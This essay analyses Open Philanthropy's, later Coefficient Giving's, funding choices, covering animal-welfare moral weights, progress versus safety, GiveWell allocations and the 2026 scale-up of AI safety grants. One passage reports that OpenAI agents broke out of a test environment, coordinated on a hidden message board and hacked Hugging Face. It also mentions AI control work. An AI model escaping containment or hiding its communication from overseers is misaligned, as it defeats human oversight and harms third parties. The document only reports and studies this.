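In November 2023, a few months before her article came out, Oehlsen had to defend the size of the animal budget. In *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare*, Ariel Simnegar (2023) calculated that animals had received an average of 17% of Open Philanthropy's non-longtermist funding each year. Simnegar wanted that share to rise to nearly a majority over several years.

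The argument drew on research into moral weights, meaning how much an animal's welfare counts relative to a person's. Open Philanthropy had paid Rethink Priorities $315,500 for this research in 2021. Under Rethink's weights, the average cage-free campaign did about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities. Simnegar argued that the conclusion would hold even if pleasure and pain made up only 1% of what matters, or if a person's welfare counted 100 times as much as an animal's because the person is human. But Simnegar allowed that the next dollar might do only a tenth as much good as the average one, which would reduce the advantage to a factor of 100. Either of the other two assumptions would then eliminate it.

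Oehlsen replied in the comments on behalf of the organisation. Open Philanthropy had separate funding bars for animals and for people, and tried to equalise returns within each area. It had not tested its figures for comparing the two areas, and staff were unsure whether they should equalise returns between them. Their own estimate of the gap was "within one order of magnitude, not three", which she considered well within the margin of error.

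She gave several reasons for the lower estimate. After seven years of funding, many of the best campaigns had already happened, and she thought the next opportunity was about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in an earlier analysis by Saulius Simcikas. Open Philanthropy's moral weights, based partly on work by Luke Muehlhauser, were lower than Rethink's. It also assumed a narrower range between an animal's best and worst experiences than one of the analyses Simnegar relied on. She understood the 1,000-fold claim to mean that improving a chicken's conditions for 0.85 years was worth as much as a year of human life.

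The decline in opportunities explains only a factor of five. The remaining assumptions must account for another factor of more than 20 to bring 1,000 down to less than ten. Oehlsen did not publish those assumptions. She was wary of giving precise numbers because staff were so unsure of them, and she could not promise a date for publishing more. Simnegar pointed out that the reply left the post's main questions unanswered, including how much extra weight Open Philanthropy gave to people just for being human.

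Oehlsen's uncertainty is a good reason not to move most of the money at once. It is a weaker reason to spend about five times as much on people as on animals, because a wide margin of error is no reason to favour either. The existing split makes more sense if the two areas shouldn't have to meet the same bar for funding, a question she left open. She said that if staff became confident that they should equalise returns, and still found large differences, she would expect the allocation to change after the teams had fair warning.

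The best technical defence of Open Philanthropy in the thread came from the researcher Carl Shulman, speaking for himself. He objected that Rethink had fixed the value of a person and then estimated animals as fractions of it, the choice of unit Karnofsky had warned about. In Shulman's view, this largely determined the result in advance. Rethink's team replied that they had considered the problem and still thought the method worth developing. Shulman also favoured giving more to animals at the margin, because Open Philanthropy supplied a huge share of the world's money for the most effective farm animal work and only a small share of global aid. He therefore reached a conclusion close to Simnegar's without using Rethink's weights.

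### Progress and safety

Some worldviews conflict more directly, because a grant that does good under one can do harm under another. In their 2025 essay *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, Berger and Oehlsen discuss this problem for science and technology. They give three examples of worldviews: speeding up growth and innovation, preventing global catastrophes, and improving the health and incomes of the world's poorest people. These examples don't include farm animals, but Coefficient Giving's current list of four worldviews has an "Animal-Inclusive" one.

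For each of the three, they explain why others spend too little. No company or country can capture all the benefits of a new idea. Catastrophic risks are global and unprecedented, so they have no natural market or group of voters. The poorest people have little money and cannot vote in rich countries.

The case for funding growth depends heavily on benefits that cross borders. Berger and Oehlsen cite an estimate by Ben Jones and Larry Summers that a dollar spent on research and development returns about $14 to society. If those gains went to people on American incomes, the score would be about 14, far below a bar of 1,000 or 2,000. Their colleagues Tom Davidson and Matt Clancy found larger returns when they counted ideas that spread to other countries. Berger and Oehlsen still claim only that the best projects clear the bar, along with efforts such as advocacy that influence much larger budgets.

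Berger and Oehlsen then argue that safety is a form of progress. They take the idea from Jason Crawford, a leading advocate of progress studies, who counts safety, along with speed and cost, among the qualities that make a technology better. A self-driving car, for example, has to be safe as well as fast for people to want it. Safety can also protect a technology from a public backlash. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, orders for new American nuclear plants dried up. Berger and Oehlsen mistakenly say that no new plants came online for 30 years, but reactors already under construction kept opening into the 1990s.

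Even if safety is a kind of progress, Berger and Oehlsen admit that it conflicts with other kinds in several ways. Excessive caution has held back nuclear power, and ethics reviews created to prevent abuse now delay harmless research for months. But companies neglect protections that cost them money and mainly benefit others. The hardest problem is that nobody can know in advance what a discovery will make possible. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors, much of modern medicine, and nuclear weapons.

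Clancy tried to weigh the benefits of science against these dangers using forecasts from a tournament. He found that the benefits far outweighed the forecast harms if he excluded rare, extreme disasters. Berger and Oehlsen see no principled reason to exclude them. They add that the organisation's biosecurity team thinks the forecasts badly underestimate biological risks, a view they find unusually plausible.

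The disagreement matters in practice because Clancy runs the Abundance and Growth Fund, which supports metascience, the study of how to fund and conduct science better. Better biology should bring better medicine, but it could also make an engineered pandemic more likely. The organisation decided to spend about 20% of the metascience portfolio on work that helps biosecurity, though not necessarily the work that would help it most. Berger and Oehlsen believe this is "enough to make the whole portfolio net-positive on biosecurity grounds".

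They show no calculation, so the figure looks like a judgement. A calculation would need two numbers: the average harm to biosecurity from each dollar in the other 80% (h), and the average benefit from each dollar in the 20% (b). The portfolio helps on balance if:

0.2 × b > 0.8 × h, or b > 4h

Each protective dollar must therefore do more than four times as much good as each ordinary dollar does harm. If it does exactly four times as much, 20% is the break-even share. If the harm is really twice as large, the share has to rise to a third. Clancy's forecasts and the biosecurity team's estimates would give very different values for h, and the essay doesn't say which staff used.

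A funder that cared only about the total might let its metascience team back the best science and pay its biosecurity team to offset the risk, probably for less money. Requiring the metascience portfolio to pass by itself is closer to the bargains Karnofsky imagined in 2018. People who put catastrophic risks first can accept the growth work because it leaves them no worse off if the 20% is enough.

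### How the division has moved

At the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy began a review of how Tuna and Moskovitz should divide their money between Global Health and Wellbeing and Global Catastrophic Risks. Berger reported in March 2024 that, as a result, the organisation would try to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find enough good grants. It had already announced that it would cut its donations to GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million a year, the 2020 level.

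One reason was that Open Philanthropy's available assets had fallen by about half during 2022, though they later recovered half of the loss. With less money, it had to raise its bar for funding grants. Many health grants score close to the bar, so a small rise rules out a lot of them. Scores for grants against catastrophic risks vary much more, and the best of those grants stay far above the bar.

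The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX also mattered, because staff had expected its charitable arm, the Future Fund, to give tens of billions of dollars to work on catastrophic risks. Losing the fund more than halved the money they expected the field to have. They assume by default that halving a field's funding doubles the good done by the next dollar, because the best remaining projects no longer have a backer. Finally, rapid advances in AI had persuaded Berger that the technology would change the world more than he had thought, and governments had become far more willing to act on its risks.

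None of this required an exchange rate between a malaria death and a reduced chance of catastrophe. Staff can judge that catastrophic risk grants have become twice as good as they were without knowing how those grants compare with bed nets. The organisation seems to start from the existing division of money between worldviews and adjust it when the opportunities under one of them improve. With this approach, a bad starting point can last a long time, which is essentially Simnegar's complaint about animals.

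In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised that year's allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, which it described as a one-off. The new allocation is about half of the $2 billion it was on track to give away in 2026, and far above the 10% that Karnofsky had once planned for straightforward charity. The halving of the bar for health grants explains the increase better than a reversal of the 2024 decision would, because so many of those grants score close to the bar. Berger had written in 2024 that he expected to revisit the division between the two portfolios before the end of 2026, and a one-off payment does not commit him to a larger share for health in later years.

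## How Coefficient Giving funds work on AI risk

In their essay on progress and safety, Berger and Oehlsen call the median outcome of AI "likely (very) positive", but they focus most of Coefficient Giving's AI work on preventing the worst outcomes. They do this because those outcomes would be extremely bad, markets do very little to prevent them, and the organisation is tiny compared with the AI industry.

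This is consistent. Suppose AI had a 90% chance of making everyone much richer and a 10% chance of killing most people. The median outcome would be excellent, but a charity might still do the most good by working on the 10% risk.

Companies already have strong reasons to make AI more capable, but much less reason to pay for protections that mainly benefit others. A company that slows down may also lose customers to a rival. Berger and Oehlsen add that many employees of leading AI companies feel trapped in a race they regret. The organisation does fund beneficial uses of AI when the people who need them have little money. One grantee, the Nobel laureate David Baker, uses AI to design proteins for vaccines and snakebite treatments.

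Companies spent more than $200 billion on AI data centres in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies AI safety received $450–750 million, or one dollar for every $270 to $440 spent on data centres. Another few hundred million dollars would hardly change how fast companies build AI, but it could double the safety field.

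### What the money pays for

*Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen's second 2025 essay, describes the dangers that worry them most. One is extreme misuse. A terrorist might use AI to design a pathogen deadlier than any in nature, or a government might use AI surveillance and propaganda to make itself impossible to remove. Another is that people could lose control of AI agents after handing them important decisions too quickly. Berger and Oehlsen also fear that military and information systems will change faster than institutions can adapt, causing a crisis to escalate by accident.

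When Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk in 2015, staff did not know which policies would help. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs the AI governance and policy team, wrote in 2020 that tighter rules in America and Europe might reduce the risk, or might increase it by moving development to countries with lower safety standards. Staff therefore paid for research, new institutions and training. By 2025 they saw more specific opportunities, which Berger and Oehlsen sort into visibility, safeguards and capacity.

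Visibility means finding out what AI systems can do, ideally before millions of people use them. Open Philanthropy paid Percy Liang at Stanford to create Cybench, a test of hacking ability that evaluators now run on new models before release. It also supports Epoch AI, which publishes data on computing power and trends in AI.

Safeguards can be technical or policy-based. Redwood Research works on AI control, which means designing precautions that hold even if a model tries to get around them. On the policy side, the think tanks RAND and the Center for a New American Security have used grants to study how to protect models from theft and how to enforce rules through AI chips.

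Capacity mostly means people who work in the field. The training programme MATS pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, and reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. BlueDot Impact has taught more than 4,500 people through online courses. These figures are good evidence that the field is growing but weaker evidence that AI is becoming safer. Cybench is a better example of success because evaluators outside the organisation chose to use it.

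Coefficient Giving's AI programme, now called *Navigating Transformative AI*, used to be called Potential Risks from Advanced AI. The new name drops the word "risks", and "transformative AI" means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The priorities have changed less than the name, since the fund's description still concentrates on misuse, accidents and loss of control.

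### Whom to fund and which rules to support

Berger and Oehlsen want AI safety to remain bipartisan. They think everyone gains from avoiding a catastrophe, and that American safety measures need support from both parties to last. Their examples of worthwhile proposals include the Senate's bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act and California's SB 53, both of which would require large developers to follow safety practices.

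Coefficient Giving also funds people who disagree with it and with each other. One group of grantees found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens. Another, at RAND, found that the models of the time did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. The Forecasting Research Institute won the top prize in a contest for essays that might change the organisation's views on AI risk, with a paper that strongly challenged those views.

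Berger and Oehlsen think governments should act now against catastrophic risks, but they are usually sceptical of rules that they don't expect to reduce those risks, and they often find rules aimed at smaller harms too restrictive. This follows from their priorities, though it will not satisfy someone whose main worry is fraud or discrimination. They give no example of a rule they consider excessive, so it is hard to tell how much regulation they would oppose.

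### How the 2025 forecasts have aged

In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Berger and Oehlsen thought this had looked bold at the time but later looked accurate or even conservative. When they wrote, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, was June 2033. A year later that date already looked late, and by September 2026 Oehlsen thought transformative AI might arrive within the next few years.

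The essay's description of AI agents became outdated even faster. In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen wrote that agents could do some computer tasks without supervision and showed early signs that they might soon automate software engineering. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a restricted test environment, coordinated through a hidden message board and spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This was a small case of the loss of control that the essay had treated mainly as a future danger.

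### The scale-up of 2026

Oehlsen set out the organisation's response in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). She wrote the post alone, unlike the 2025 essays. She writes in the first person about leading the AI and biosecurity grants for 18 months, and Coefficient Giving's newsletter names her as the author.

She has two main reasons for spending faster. First, she now expects transformative AI sooner because of rapid progress, the rise of AI agents that write code, the very fast revenue growth of AI companies, and her daily use of the technology. She is unsure about these forecasts, but thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer. Second, she expects a wave of new donations. Charities need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them now than in two years, and receiving it now helps them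 use later donations well.

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | over $1 billion expected | over $150 million by September |

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI work in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its biosecurity funding also grew faster than planned. In a call for proposals that closed in May, it had expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity over the whole year.

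Larger grants account for much of the growth. The catastrophic risks teams made most of their grants over $20 million in 2026. The largest for AI safety is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation where Geoffrey Irving will lead research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch, more than double Epoch's support over the previous four years.

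Oehlsen has also removed steps from the approval process. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first talking with staff, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, secured $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Claire Zabel runs a team that plans specifically for transformative AI within a few years, while the other AI teams plan for a range of possible dates.

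The case for speed is strong because the organisation had been slow. Berger admitted in March 2025 that it should have expanded technical safety funding earlier. Staff had struggled to hire qualified people, and poor results from earlier grants had discouraged them. They were also slow to notice that more capable models were making the research more productive by letting researchers test long-predicted dangers on real systems. But having fewer reviewers means fewer chances to catch a bad grant, just as grants are getting larger. Oehlsen doesn't estimate how many more mistakes she expects.

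Diminishing returns are another concern. The staff's usual rule of thumb is that doubling a field's funding halves the good done by the next dollar. Coefficient Giving's AI spending is growing by at least $830 million between 2024 and 2026. If other philanthropists' spending stayed at its 2024 level, that increase alone would cut the value of the next dollar to between a third and a half of what it was. The expansion is still worthwhile if the research has become two or three times as productive, or the danger two or three times as urgent. Oehlsen and Berger give reasons to think both productivity and urgency have increased, but no figures.

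Staff time is now a tighter limit than money. Oehlsen says it is the main constraint on her teams, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post from the organisation's AI staff, describes tens of billions of dollars waiting on a tiny number of advisers.

Project Tailwind, which Oehlsen launched with her post, addresses a related shortage of people to start new organisations. The team wants founders to build AI equivalents of aviation's accident investigators and finance's independent auditors. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* describes a public call for proposals, a network of talent scouts and a bounty for referring someone who becomes a successful founder. Oehlsen particularly wants to hear from staff at leading AI companies, many of whom she thinks could do more good by starting their own projects. The call for proposals was still open when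 a later newsletter came out.

### Reconciling the totals

Berger reported roughly $50 million in spending for 2024, while Oehlsen reported $168 million. He counted only technical safety research projects, and she also included security and fieldbuilding.

Rosenfeld and his colleague had forecast well over $500 million in AI and biosecurity grants in 2025, but Oehlsen's figures add up to $416 million. Grants for AI policy may explain some of the difference, since she doesn't mention policy in her category. The teams may also have given less than they expected.

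For 2026, the $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations and Oehlsen's figures for AI and biosecurity add up to more than $2.15 billion. That exceeds the reported total of $2 billion, even without counting any money for farm animals, science or economic growth.

Timing probably explains part of the mismatch. Oehlsen counts commitments, some of which cover two or three years of work. Some of the GiveWell money may also go out after 2026, because GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) forecasts total grants of about $1 billion for the year, including money from other donors. The $2 billion figure was probably also too low. In the interview behind that figure, Berger told Smith that the organisation had already spent more than twice its total for 2025, which would put it above $2 billion by September.

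### The limits set by the main donor

Good Ventures still supplies most of the money, so its preferences restrict what the AI teams can fund. By late 2024 it had withdrawn from several areas and told staff that it was not the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. Berger acknowledged on the Effective Altruism Forum that Good Ventures had made the decision to withdraw itself, rather than leaving staff to weigh the pros and cons.

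This is awkward for an organisation that wants AI safety to be bipartisan. Replying to critics around the end of 2024, Muehlhauser said most people in AI policy were personally left of centre, which made work with conservatives especially urgent. His team regularly recommended such work to other donors. He said millions of dollars were available for it, but there were too few good proposals. One critic answered that a funder's known reluctance discourages people from making proposals. Both could be right, and counting proposals cannot settle the question because the count omits any that people were discouraged from writing.

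The same critic guessed that Good Ventures accounted for about 95% of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied it, especially for his own team. Berger later reported a 15% share for other donors in 2024, which supports Muehlhauser, although the critic wanted to exclude grants those donors would have made anyway.

Good Ventures has since relaxed some of its limits. Berger announced that it would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case, and would support work on whether AI systems could deserve moral concern. He did not think this changed much in practice, because staff could already take good proposals to other donors.

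The organisation's pitch to those donors suggests that the limits make its grants less effective. In October 2025 it said it could typically offer them grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures was funding. Part of the advantage comes from policy groups that need varied backers to be credible, and from grantees that want only a minority of their money from any one source. The rest comes from good projects that Good Ventures declines, which a single donor without those preferences would fund before those last grants.

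### The charge of hostility to technology

Some people in the AI industry think safety fears are overstated and see the organisation as an opponent of progress. Muehlhauser replied that he and his colleagues are big fans of most technology, and pointed to their funding for science and innovation. They make exceptions for a few technologies they consider extremely dangerous, including nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and superhuman AI. The organisation's choice of Caleb Watney to lead its American AI policy work in 2026 also suggests that it isn't hostile to technology, since he had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes innovation.

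The critics are right that the organisation wants to constrain AI companies. Muehlhauser called the companies' precautions inadequate and wanted substantial regulation, including measures that nearly all the companies oppose. He has also written that, since 2010, his instinct has been that building superintelligence under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone, though he is less sure once he takes other people's views into account. Even so, he is much more pessimistic than Berger and Oehlsen, whose median outlook is "very positive", so their essays do not represent the views of everyone who makes the grants.

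In 2025, Berger wondered whether his own side, the safety advocates, had caused some of the hostility by overstepping. He noted that the first version of a California AI bill had mobilised thoughtful opponents.

### Reputation and openness

Other critics think the organisation is too careful. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund that GiveWell had won donors' trust by publishing its reasoning, and that Coefficient Giving had largely stopped doing so. In his view, it now puts much of its effort into protecting its funders' reputations and positioning itself to direct future money. He also thinks full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they judge, and that the organisation did better when its staff spent part of their time on published research.

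Muehlhauser had already answered the related complaint that grantees must avoid controversy. He said the organisation had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with its basic premises, and that several grantees regularly criticised leading AI companies, though he wished more would. He also corrected a colleague whose list of examples included journalists at Vox's Future Perfect, which the organisation had never funded.

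His reply addresses criticism of AI companies better than it addresses Habryka's point about published reasoning. Coefficient Giving has since started a Substack where staff write about their fields, but a donor can't use essays about AI to check why Resolution received $160 million. Oehlsen's post lists the amounts and grantmakers for several large grants but gives only a sentence or two on why each is worth the money.

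### When AI companies' fortunes pay for safety

TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) makes a different criticism. Much of the next wave of safety funding will come from people who own shares in AI companies, and TNW warns that if those shares crash, the budget for scrutinising AI will shrink just as the need for scrutiny grows. Its example is the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to investigate, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers. Redwood had received $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November.

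Anthropic has since gone public. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that the existing money, Moskovitz's own wealth, also depends heavily on AI.

Whether a crash would be as damaging as TNW warns depends on its cause. If investors pulled out because AI had stopped improving, there would be less new danger to study, and one commenter on Chen's questions thought funding might then matter much less. If they pulled out after a serious accident, safety groups would lose income when governments and the public most needed them.

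In his public answer, Berger told Smith that governments move too slowly, that companies shouldn't regulate themselves, and that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. These are good reasons for philanthropists to pay for outside scrutiny, but they don't make the funding more stable.

Coefficient Giving has done more about conflicts of interest. It sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, so it could gain from policies that raise the value of those companies. In October 2026, Against Malaria Foundation announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that it would receive any shares from these investments. By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a stake. The policy does not cover shares owned by Coefficient Giving's donors, which are likely to be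 worth far more.
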